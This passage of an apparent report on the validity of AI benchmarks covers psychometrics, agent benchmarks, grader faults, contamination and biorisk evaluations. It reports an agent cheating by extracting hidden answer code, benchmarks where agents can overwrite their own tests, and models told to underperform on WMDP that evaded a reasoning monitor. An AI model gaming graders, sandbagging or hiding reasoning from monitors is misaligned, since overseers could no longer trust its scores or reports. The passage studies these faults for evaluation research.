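| Pupils, California's science test | 48% | 0.32 | 8 |
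| Navy machinist's mates | 60% | 0.19 | 17 |
| Marine riflemen | 55% | 0.12 | 35 |

If one task has a reliability of g, then n similar tasks have a reliability of about

ng / (1 + (n − 1)g)

For the science experiments, g is 0.15, and 23 tasks give 3.45/4.30, or 0.80.

Multiple-choice science tests also need many questions, typically about 40, but pupils can answer those in one sitting. Tasks on the California test took about 15 minutes each. Shavelson and colleagues estimate that a dependable score would take two and a half hours of testing, even for the group that needed the fewest tasks.

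If pupils do each task only once, researchers can't separate the effect of the task from the effect of the day, so some of the apparent task effect may be due to the day. *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, a 1999 follow-up, discusses this criticism by Cronbach and colleagues. When 26 pupils did the paper towel and woodlouse experiments in both May and October, 32% of the variance came from pupils being better at one experiment than the other on both dates, and 59% came from pupils whose better experiment changed between the dates.

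The practical tests may still have measured something that written questions missed. Shavelson and colleagues tested 186 pupils on two experiments in four ways: an examiner watched them, a marker read their notebooks, they used a computer simulation, or they answered short written questions. The average correlation between pairs of methods was only 0.42. Notebook scores agreed well with scores from direct observation, but scores from the simulation and the written questions agreed less well with either. Some of the disagreement must be noise, because there were only two experiments.

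### Giving AI agents paid work

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* from 240 real freelance projects that professionals had completed. An AI agent gets the same brief and files, and people judge whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the professional's. The score is the share of projects that meet this standard. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

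GPT-6 Astra, like other leading models, scores close to full marks on GPQA Diamond. It succeeded on only about one in five of the freelance projects, while Fable 5.2 succeeded on about two in five. With 240 projects, a 20-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The index therefore shows a difference between leading models that GPQA can't, though it counts work that needs only a small correction as a failure.

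METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Contractors do most of the tasks to establish how long they take, and models then attempt each one six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which amounts to estimating the chance of success on a task that takes people t hours as

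1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success, and k measures how fast its success rate falls as tasks get longer. This is item response theory again, with difficulty measured by how long the task takes a person. If k is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon has an 80% chance of completing a task of just under seven hours.

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models have reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Most of the tasks involve software. Horizons are based on how long tasks take a person, not how long a model works alone, and a model may finish a long task much faster.

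METR also tried tasks that no program can grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI tests for METR's researchers, who found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that METR had only a few such tasks, which makes it hard to predict how quickly models will improve on them.

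METR's time horizon underrepresents professional work in which nobody can say in advance what a good result looks like. METR acknowledges that its tasks are "cleaner" than paid work, come with clear instructions, and rarely require dealing with other people. In its earlier research, agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

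Faisal describes an attempt by Ramez Naam, an author and investor, to estimate how much this matters. Naam used internal data published by Google DeepMind and OpenAI to work out the length of real task that models complete 80% of the time. He got about nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI, while figures extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. The exact ratios deserve little weight, because the companies' staff may give models unusually hard tasks or judge success differently. But even a much smaller gap would be a problem for anyone using the horizon to predict how a model will do in an office.

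### What does the grader check?

On a multiple-choice test, the grader compares the whole answer with the key. In a test built from real tasks, an agent may produce a program, a changed database or a folder of documents, and the grading program usually checks only some properties of that output.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, audited ten popular agent benchmarks against two conditions. The first is that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. The second is that the grader reports success if and only if the agent completed the task. Seven of the ten benchmarks violated the first condition, and seven violated the second.

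| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores | Type of fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline customer service) | An agent passes impossible requests by doing nothing | A do-nothing agent scores 38% | Construct-irrelevant easiness |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | An agent can overwrite the tests that grade it | Up to 100% with no task solved | Construct-irrelevant easiness |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests vary the numbers in the data but not its shape or layout | About 31 points too high | Underrepresentation |
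| OSWorld (using a web browser) | Websites changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one agent | Construct-irrelevant difficulty |

On τ-bench, which tests customer service agents, an agent that never answers scored higher than one based on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. That ranking would have misled a buyer who relied on it to choose an agent.

Benchmark makers can repair faults like these. Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security flaws in websites. The benchmark's grader gave credit whenever a certain command appeared in the database's log, even if the command never ran. This had inflated scores by 32.5 points.

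A grader can also leave out part of what the task plainly requires. In October 2026, Hua, Na and colleagues audited 25 public tasks from APEX-SWE, a benchmark of commercially useful software work, for *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*. One task asks for a script that uploads a company's list of users to online storage. Six tests check things like whether the script runs and puts a correctly formatted file in the right place, but none compares the uploaded list with the original. Hua and colleagues wrote three faulty scripts that all passed. One uploaded five made-up users, another uploaded only the first user, and the third scrambled every email address.

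They concluded that in 13 of the 25 tasks, an agent could alter content from the source data and still pass every test. They confirmed this for two tasks by running programs and judged the other 11 from the test code. A second researcher independently classified the tasks and agreed on 21 of the 25. The team settled the other four using written definitions.

This is construct underrepresentation, even though the tasks are realistic. The job includes keeping records accurate, but the score doesn't measure that. The fault can only raise scores, but the audit doesn't show by how much, since Hua and colleagues didn't measure how often real agents corrupt data. In the upload task, one extra check rejected all three bad scripts and still accepted the correct one.

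Some realistic tasks end in an answer as short as a multiple-choice letter. In OfficeQA Pro, an agent has to find figures in old US Treasury bulletins and calculate a result from them. Hua and colleagues point out that the grader checks only the final number, so an agent gets full credit if it recalls the number from its training without opening a bulletin.

### How much of the score belongs to the harness?

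An agent's score also depends on its harness. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, extend item response theory to separate the harness's contribution from the model's. In their formula, the chance of success is

1 / (1 + e^(−(m + s − b)))

where m is the ability of the model, s is the contribution of the harness and b is the difficulty of the task. A harness one unit better therefore helps as much as a model one unit better.

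Under this formula, if two models use the same harness, changing it never changes which model is better. But public rankings often compare models in different harnesses, so a model may lead because of its tools. The formula also assumes that a good harness helps every model equally on this scale, which may not be true of a model trained to work with one particular harness.

Testing every model in the same harness is simple, but that harness may suit one model better than another. METR instead tries out harnesses on a small set of practice tasks and picks a suitable one for each model. Each model is then more likely to perform at its best, but part of any difference in scores may come from METR's choice of harnesses.

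If people read the score as a measure of the model alone, harness effects are construct-irrelevant variance. For a company buying a finished coding assistant, the harness is part of the product, so its effect belongs in the score.

### When agents game the grading

An agent with access to a computer can sometimes raise its score without doing the task, by finding the expected answer or exploiting a weakness in the grader. In its predeployment evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (2026), METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model tested on its standard harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. OpenAI had to approve METR's summary before publication, so METR is unlikely to have exaggerated the cheating.

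Cheating raises scores through construct-irrelevant easiness, meaning the agent gains points without using the ability being tested, but testers can't simply subtract those points. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, of which 60 succeed honestly, 20 fail honestly and 20 involve cheating. It scores 80% if cheating counts as success, 60% if it counts as failure, and 75% if the testers discard those attempts. Counting cheating as failure is right for judging whether to trust the agent with a job, but it may understate the agent's technical ability, because the agent might have solved some of those tasks honestly. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how cheating was counted and how much of it METR had detected.

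Models can also gain points on multiple-choice tests by picking up clues from the options, but a model that only receives a question and returns a letter can't change the answer key.

### Fewer tasks at a higher price

Realistic tests are expensive and slow to run. Running one agent on SWE-bench Verified costs $350 to $500 on average, according to Ge and colleagues. METR's evaluations involve about 1,000 attempts and take at least one to two weeks, partly because people review suspicious results.

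Finding out how hard long tasks are also takes a lot of skilled work. According to its January 2026 update, METR had measured human working times for only five of the 31 tasks in its collection that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. Timing one person on each of the 31 tasks would take at least 248 hours. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November collection are estimates too. An error in those times changes a model's horizon even if the model's abilities stay the same.

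Technical choices in the analysis also matter more when there are few hard tasks. A METR analysis from March 2026 reports that correcting one mistake in its curve fitting lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, but had less effect on those of earlier models.

Repeating the same tasks reduces chance error less than adding new ones. METR says that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, and a tester has 60 attempts to use. With ten tasks and six attempts at each, the score would have a typical chance error of about 13 percentage points. With 60 different tasks and one attempt at each, the error would be about 6.5 points. Repeats are still necessary for measuring consistency, and they let AI researchers separate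 differences between tasks from differences between attempts at the same task. That is much harder with pupils, who remember their earlier attempts.

Tests built from real tasks are usually worth the extra cost for judging whether an agent can finish a job. More careful grading can fix the faults in APEX-SWE and τ-bench, but it can't make a multiple-choice question show whether an agent notices its own mistakes. However, 25 software tasks, or the 11 in Epoch AI's study of its own staff's work, are too few to distinguish between agents of similar ability. If agents' performance varies from task to task as much as the pupils' and marines' did, a single impressive demonstration is very weak evidence of how an agent will do on the next job.

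Multiple-choice tests are still better for measuring broad knowledge. A medical test can ask about hundreds of diseases in the time an agent takes to work through a few patients' records, and anyone can check the grading. Multiple-choice tests are also better for isolating a particular weakness. An agent that fails to repair a website may have misread an error message, lacked the right tool or run out of time. Similarly, a learner driver who pulls out in front of another car at a roundabout may not know who has priority, or may know but misjudge the other car's speed. The road test shows that the learner isn't ready, and a written question about priority helps the instructor find out why.

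## Do validity ideas made for human examinees apply to AI systems?

The theory of validity grew out of tests for schoolchildren, students and recruits. Much of its mathematics works as well for AI systems, since a table of which questions each model got right has the same form as a table of pupils' answers. But the theory also relies on facts about people that examiners seldom need to mention. One is that candidates usually haven't read the exam beforehand, which AI researchers can't assume about their models.

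### How AI researchers have taken up the theory

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences. Of these benchmarks, 18.5% used only multiple choice and 17.8% used only free response, while many others mixed formats. Just over half of the articles (53.4%) offered evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers intended, and 16.0% used statistical tests or margins of error to compare results.

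These figures are rough, because when two people reviewed the same article, their agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect. The standard for evidence was also low. An argument that the tasks resembled real programming work could count, so the share of benchmarks with strong evidence is probably well below half.

Bean and colleagues also warn against reusing human exams without considering why they were designed as they were. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. That makes sense for teenagers working by hand, but a model that does well on the AIME may still fail when the numbers get larger, and the exam would not reveal this weakness.

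*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) starts from the claim that someone wants to make about a score, so a test may support a narrow claim very well even if it can't support a broader one. For example, to claim from GPQA scores that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, a researcher mainly has to check that the questions cover those subjects and that the result holds for similar questions. If the claim isn't limited to multiple-choice questions, it also needs evidence from other formats. A claim about general reasoning needs far more, including an account of what reasoning consists of and how GPQA relates to it.

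The statistical tools have transferred most easily. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) describes adaptive testing, in which a program picks each question to suit the examinee's estimated ability. Tests such as the GRE have worked this way for years. Across 22 benchmarks and 172 language models, the method recovered benchmark scores to within 2% while using only 1 to 18% of the questions. But because the shorter test is built to reproduce the full benchmark's score, it doesn't show that the benchmark measures the right thing.

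### What a model's training changes

Students' scores on questions with and without answer options can correlate at around 0.9, perhaps because students learn to recognise and produce answers in the same lessons. A developer can separate these two skills by training a model on thousands of multiple-choice questions. The correlation depends on who takes the tests as well as on the questions, so researchers have to measure it separately for models, and probably repeat the measurement as training methods change.

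Models may also have learned from text that contained the test questions or close copies of them, a problem called contamination. Bean and colleagues think it is likely even when developers act in good faith, because popular benchmarks are widely available online. Models did significantly worse on a new set of questions that researchers wrote to resemble GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, than on GSM8K itself. Contamination is the likely reason, though new questions can also turn out harder than their writers intended.

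Contamination can widen or narrow the gap between multiple-choice and free-response scores, depending on what the model has memorised. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the questions in a four-option test and guesses at the rest. It would average 70% with options and 60% without. Now suppose it has memorised the answers to a random fifth of the questions. If it has memorised their wording, it would average 76% with options and 68% without, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8. If it has memorised only the letters, it would average 76% and 60%, so the gap grows to 16. Shuffling the options would remove the advantage from memorisation in the second case but not in the first. A small gap between formats is therefore not enough to show that a free-response score is sound.

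The closest human parallel to a model's prior exposure to test content is teaching to the test. In their roadmap, Truong and colleagues count this among the strongest parallels between human testing and AI evaluation, because exposure inflates scores in both. Memorisation also changes what a question measures. A geometry problem that required several steps of reasoning becomes a test of memory for a model that has seen the solution, even though its wording and topic are the same. In Messick's terms, the test still covers the content but no longer covers the process.

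Benchmark makers can keep some questions secret or write programs that generate new ones, which is easy for tasks such as rotating cube figures. Bean and colleagues describe a slower problem that these measures don't solve. Developers keep the training methods that do well on popular benchmarks, so over the years their methods come to suit those benchmarks even if no model has seen the questions.

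### Who are the examinees?

Test makers set question difficulty using a sample from a defined population, such as English-speaking adults. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, ask what the equivalent population would be for language models. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many were adaptations of a few original models.

Related models carry less information than their number suggests. Suppose a study tests 40 models from eight families of five, and the correlation between scores within a family is 0.7. By a standard formula, the average score is only as precise as an average from

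40 / (1 + (5 − 1) × 0.7) ≈ 10.5

unrelated models. Repeated answers from one model are an even poorer substitute for different examinees. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, warns against treating 1,000 answers from one model as 1,000 participants, because this makes the margins of error far too narrow.

The population of AI models also changes quickly. Norms for a school test can last for years, while a benchmark's difficulty estimates may come from models that nobody uses any more. One model name can also refer to several versions that perform differently. According to Truong and colleagues' roadmap, GPT-3.5's estimated ability on a safety benchmark rose during the first half of 2023 and fell sharply with the November version, so the June score would have overstated the later version's ability.

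### Does a score mean the same for a person and a model?

A test has measurement invariance if examinees with the same ability have the same chance of each result, whichever group they belong to. Sühr and colleagues give the formal definition. If X is the set of answers, ξ the ability and g the group, then for every level of ability y,

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

where F is the distribution of the answers. Researchers often check this with a simpler model of each question i:

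Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here λ measures how strongly the answer depends on the ability, α measures how easy the question is at a given ability, and ε is noise. A weaker form of invariance, which requires only λ to be the same in both groups, isn't enough for comparing average scores. If answer options give models a clue that people of equal ability don't notice, α is higher for models, and a model can outscore a person without having more of the ability.

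The best-known failures come from personality questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Dorner and colleagues, who gave three language models a standard questionnaire. The models tended to agree with statements whether they described a trait or its opposite, and their answers didn't group into the five traits found in people. Some of the usual reliability statistics still looked good.

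Ability tests are less exposed to that fault, because a model can't get a mathematics problem right by agreeing with it. But equal scores on an ability test can still mean different things for a person and a model. Suppose half the questions in a rotation test use small angles and half use large ones. A person might get 80% of the first half and 40% of the second, while a model that calculates with coordinates gets 60% of each. Both score 60% overall, but on a new test made mostly of large rotations, the person's score would fall and the model's wouldn't.

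SpatiaLab's results are a warning that invariance may not hold between people and models. Answer options raised people's scores far more than guessing could explain, but didn't do the same for GPT-5-mini. However, the people were also better at the task, and options may help strong examinees more, so the results don't prove that invariance fails. To find out, researchers would have to compare people and models with similar free-response scores, question by question.

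Invariance can also fail between two models. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions. In a simple average over all questions, a gain of one percentage point in law counts nearly six times as much as the same gain in chemistry. A developer can therefore raise a model's MMLU score considerably by training it on legal texts, but few people would call that a rise in general intelligence.

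### How did the model reach its answer?

Messick wanted evidence of the mental steps behind an answer, which psychologists call response process evidence. For language models, the nearest equivalent of thinking aloud is written reasoning, but this record is incomplete and becoming less complete.

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a UK AI Security Institute report, that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening. For example, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models in the tests could solve only problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

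If a model answers a folding question with a single letter, we can't infer that it guessed, because it may have done a lot of work that doesn't appear in its answer. A page of sensible reasoning is also weaker evidence than it seems, since the model may have relied on something it didn't write down. People's reports of their own thinking have gaps too, but a psychologist can at least assume that a student who answered in two seconds didn't work through a long calculation first.

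Experiments can partly make up for this. Sühr and colleagues note that researchers can change the options or their order and observe the effect on the same model. Choices-only tests and tests without the picture likewise show what an answer depends on, even if the steps in between stay hidden.

Lin describes a case in which such a change showed that a model's high score was misleading. In one test of social understanding, examinees read about someone who makes a tactless remark and judge what that person knew. Llama 2 70B did better than people, but it strongly tended to answer that the character didn't know, which happened to be right in the original stories. When researchers added stories in which the character did know, the model failed to adjust.

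The form of a question can also hide an ability. In the same research, GPT-4 often gave no definite answer when asked directly whether a character knew something, but it answered correctly when asked whether the character more likely knew or didn't know. Offering two possibilities removed an obstacle that had little to do with social understanding.

Free-response tests have their own obstacles. Lin recounts a dispute over Tower of Hanoi puzzles, in which models had to move a stack of discs between pegs. Researchers took the models' failures as evidence of limited reasoning, but a critic replied that some of the answers were too long for the models to write out. A puzzle with 15 discs takes at least 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 moves, so a model could be using the correct method and still run out of space.

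### Three views of what validity requires

Validity theorists disagree about what it takes to show that a test measures something, and their disagreement matters more for models than for people. Nobody doubts that people have some spatial ability, so a psychologist can go straight to measuring it. But if a developer says that a model "has spatial reasoning" because it scored 90% on multiple-choice questions about rotation, folding and views, part of the question is whether the model has any such ability to measure.

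In Messick's unified view, validity is one overall judgement that draws on every kind of evidence. The developer would have to show that the questions cover the main parts of spatial reasoning, that the model doesn't use clues in the options to find the right answers, and that its scores correlate more with scores on other spatial tests than with scores on vocabulary tests. The effects of using the score would matter too. Validity would be a matter of degree, perhaps strong for folding and weak for finding a route.

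Denny Borsboom and two colleagues rejected this approach in 2004. In Lin's summary of their causal view, a test is valid only if the attribute exists in whatever is being tested and changes in the attribute cause changes in the scores. Correlations with other tests can't establish either condition. The strongest evidence would come from inside the model. If researchers found where it represents a cup as left of a plate and altered that representation, its answer should change from "left" to "right". Moving the cup in the picture is much easier, but shows only that the answer depends on the cup's position, not what in the model connects the two.

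Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen raised a more practical objection in 2007. They argued that putting everything under construct validity blurs the differences between kinds of evidence, and that test makers should look first at a test's content and treat the usefulness of its scores as a separate matter. Salaudeen and colleagues take a similar position on AI. Under this approach, the developer would list the tasks that belong to spatial reasoning and show which of them the test includes. The list would include routes and drawing, which the test leaves out, so the underrepresentation would be clear before anyone ran a model. The claim would then narrow to something like "answers questions about rotation, folding and views when given four options".

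Some models got questions right on the coloured-cube tests without seeing the pictures, by giving the same number every time. A check of content would miss this fault, because an expert reading the questions would find nothing wrong with them. On the causal view, those correct answers are not evidence of spatial ability, because spatial ability did not produce them. Messick's approach would also detect the fault, but only if somebody looked for evidence about how the models reached their answers.

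The causal view sets the hardest standard, and few claims about models' abilities could meet it today. It is the right standard for explaining how a model works, but it is stricter than necessary for predicting whether a robot will put boxes on the correct shelf. A content list backed by checks for shortcuts is more realistic for that purpose.

### Do human constructs fit machines at all?

Sühr and colleagues argue against using human tests on AI at all. They compare it to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor might show a number, but nobody would take a reading of zero to mean that the robot had died. They think researchers should find out how models differ from each other and build tests for those differences, even if the resulting traits have no human counterpart.

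The argument is strongest for traits defined by human experience. Anxiety involves a body and a fear of what may happen to it, and a model can write "I worry about the future" without either. But people can define spatial reasoning and agentic ability by what a system has to achieve. For example, they can judge a delivery robot by whether it reaches the right door, whatever goes on inside it. Human tests of these abilities may still be wrong for models, since a rotation item that samples a student's spatial ability well may not do the same for a model's. That is a reason to recheck the items, but not to give up the construct.

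When a human construct seems not to apply to AI systems, the test format may sometimes be part of the reason. Lin reports that models gave inconsistent patterns of answers to conventional questionnaires about values. When Ye and colleagues analysed text that models wrote freely, the values expressed in it largely fitted the structure predicted by a leading psychological theory. This doesn't prove that models hold values, since their text may partly echo the human writing they learned from. But the questionnaire results alone would not have been enough to conclude that there was no structure.

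As a middle course, Lin proposes defining a "computational analog" of a human construct. The analog of conscientiousness might be how consistently a model keeps to a goal and a format, with no assumption that it has self-discipline. Agentic ability in AI systems is already defined in much the same way.

### Is prediction enough?

Others would ask only whether a score is useful, not what it means. Sühr and colleagues describe the computer scientist Moritz Hardt as seeing benchmarks mainly as a way to rank models and drive progress. Good evidence supports this use. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of two famous image-recognition benchmarks, models' accuracy changed but their ranking stayed much the same, so someone who only wants to pick the better of two models doesn't need a theory of vision.

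Sühr and colleagues accept that rankings are useful but reply that the order is stable only when the models have learned from the same data. Developers of language models use different data and often keep it secret. In other studies, the relation between results on old and new test sets disappeared or even reversed. Comparisons between people and models are even harder to justify, because the two have learned from very different things.

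Truong and colleagues defend a more ambitious kind of prediction. To test a benchmark's usefulness, they want researchers to register forecasts of how models will do on questions nobody has written yet, and of how unreleased models will perform, then score those forecasts against the results. They see this as complementing construct theory, which can help explain why a forecast fails. For example, a forecast may depend on models having learned to recognise and produce answers together. A researcher who knows this can expect the forecast to become less reliable when a developer starts training on multiple-choice questions alone.

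A company that uses short questions to predict scores on an agent benchmark still has to check whether the benchmark measures an agent's ability to do the job. On the original τ-bench, an agent that did nothing scored higher than one based on GPT-4o, so a perfect forecast would have ranked the do-nothing agent higher too.

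## Which decisions can rest on a multiple-choice score?

A driving instructor can use monthly mock theory tests to check whether a pupil is learning the rules, but the scores would be a poor reason to let the pupil drive to work alone. In Kane's chain, the monthly check needs little more than sound scoring and generalisation, while the decision to let the pupil drive alone depends on extrapolation to the road.

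AI companies use multiple-choice scores to track a model's progress during training, rank models, certify them as fit for a job and judge whether they are dangerous.

### Tracking a model during training

Developers save copies of a model, called snapshots, during training. Anthropic, for example, tests several snapshots of each new model for dangerous abilities and looks at the trend as well as the final scores.

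A multiple-choice score can be too high or too low and still show whether a model has improved, as long as the error is predictable. For example, a model that guesses blindly on a four-option test when it doesn't know the answer will already have gotten right about a quarter of the questions it later learns to answer. This shrinks its measured gain by a quarter but doesn't turn the gain into a loss.

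Small changes are also easier to detect when every snapshot answers the same questions. Suppose a model goes from 700 to 720 correct answers out of 1,000. If the scores came from separate sets of questions, that 2-point difference could easily be chance. But if they came from the same set, and 60 answers changed from wrong to right while 40 changed from right to wrong, the typical chance error is √(60 + 40) = 10 questions, and the gain of 20 is twice that.

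Multiple-choice scores become unreliable for tracking a model's progress when training changes how the model takes the test. This may have happened in SpatiaLab's training experiment, where only the multiple-choice score rose much. An occasional free-response check, graded by answer matching, would guard against this.

Researchers sometimes want a score to fall. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of 4,157 four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. *ICCU* (2026) uses a version with 3,668. The questions roughly measure knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, and researchers use them to test "unlearning", which means removing such knowledge from a model. A good method lowers the WMDP score but barely changes the score on a general test such as MMLU.

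A model that still has the knowledge could score lower on WMDP because it has stopped choosing the right letters. Li and colleagues therefore also looked for the answers in their model's internal activity and tried to draw them out with adversarial prompts. Neither method recovered the knowledge.

### Ranking models

A fair ranking requires every model to take the same test under the same conditions. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) shows how hard this can be. It has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists it among the three tests AI companies most often use to assess biological risk. Each question describes a situation, sometimes with an image, followed by four to ten statements. A model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Four statements allow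 16 answers and ten allow 1,024, so blind guessing scores very low.

In 2026 Anthropic updated the software it uses to run the test. Claude Opus 5 had beaten Claude Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 on the old version, but Mythos 5 won by 0.59 to 0.55 on the new one. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful. By the usual formula, two such scores on a 322-question test typically differ by about 0.04 by chance, so neither result is good evidence about which model knows more virology.

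How refusals are scored can also change a ranking. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the VCT, tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a similar set of questions about human pathogens, and it scored 64.7%. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 did better on the questions they answered, but Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the test and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. GPT-5.5 comes first if refusals count as wrong answers and third if they don't count at all. A vaccine laboratory choosing an assistant should count refusals as wrong because they don't help its staff, but someone comparing what the models know should not.

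Scores with the same name may come from different tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results only for the VCT questions without images and warns readers not to take them as results for the whole test. It also says the full test has 279 questions, not 322.

### Certifying a model for a job

The best model in a ranking may still not be good enough for a particular job. A test used to certify a model for that job has to cover every part of it where failure would matter, and the pass mark has to be based on how well models with that score do the work.

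Human experts' average score on a test is not necessarily a suitable pass mark. Virologists averaged 22.1% on the VCT, while Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. But Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the few world-leading specialists whose expertise is needed to develop a new kind of biological or chemical weapon. Experts who worked with the model found that it rarely produced new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and gave some figures that turned out to be guesses. Choosing which of several statements are true gives a model little opportunity to show these faults.

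Anthropic also commissioned an exercise that was closer to real work. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops against an imaginary engineered disease. Only two of the biologists specialised in plant diseases. Their teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs. The specialists did notice that parts of one approach conflicted, which the model had missed. The exercise addresses whether a model can make up for a missing specialist, which a VCT score does not, but five teams are too few to settle the question.

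METR (2026) also used realistic work to assess whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up Anthropic's AI research. It relied mainly on long, difficult tasks, including a version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible.

### What knowledge can show about danger

Knowledge is necessary for a task if nobody can do the task without it, and sufficient if anyone who has it can do the task. A courier needs to know the address to deliver a parcel, but also needs a vehicle and a way past the locked front door. If K means having the knowledge and S means succeeding, then

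if S requires K, the absence of K rules out S, but the presence of K does not guarantee S.

Li and colleagues think a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help someone misuse it. They also think a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps needed to make a weapon.

A low score on a test of dangerous knowledge is reassuring only if nobody involved can get the missing knowledge elsewhere. A person who already has specialist knowledge might still use a model for planning. WMDP is also designed to test knowledge close to the most dangerous facts instead of the facts themselves, so a low score is only indirect evidence that a model lacks them.

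The test also has to draw out everything the model can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told two models to do badly on WMDP, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When they also told the models to avoid detection, a monitor that read the models' written reasoning caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of GPT-6 Astra's. The experiment shows that a tester could mistake deliberate errors for a lack of knowledge. It doesn't show that the models underperform by choice, because they were following instructions.

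A high score may accurately measure knowledge but be a poor guide to the chance of success. Suppose a project requires some knowledge, and its other requirements, such as manual skill and spotting mistakes, are all met only 10% of the time. If a model raises someone's chance of having the knowledge from 50% to 90%, their chance of success rises only from 5% to 9%. A knowledge test would show a large improvement, but an experiment with 75 people in each group would probably fail to detect the increase in success.

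### A trial with beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help people do real laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They had chosen the models partly for their VCT scores.

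Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on five tasks that stood in for producing a virus. They worked alone, and the instructions set goals without explaining how to reach them.

Of the 77 people with access to models, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

This doesn't show that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. For example, 68.8% of them succeeded in keeping cells alive, compared with 55.3% of people without models. In an analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks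 and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The results are therefore compatible with anything from a small hindrance to more than a doubling.

The models' strong test scores may not have carried over to the trial partly because experts write the test questions, whereas a beginner has to work out what to ask and then recognise a wrong answer. In one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. Anthropic's testers noticed a similar problem with Mythos 5.1, whose errors tended to go uncorrected when users didn't know enough to challenge them. Manual skill is another likely reason. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment.

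The trial used models from mid-2025 and measured only how much they helped beginners, not what a model could do by itself or when used by an expert. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. But the trial gives a good reason not to treat a VCT score above the expert average as a forecast that beginners will succeed.

### How companies use the scores

One AI developer's tests for weapons risks included the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark by late 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both used the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) alongside other evidence.

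OpenAI used four tests to judge whether GPT-6 Astra could meaningfully help beginners create known biological threats. It based the thresholds on experts' results. In the last column, every refusal is counted as a correct answer to give an upper limit on the score.

| Test | Format | Threshold | Score | Score with refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
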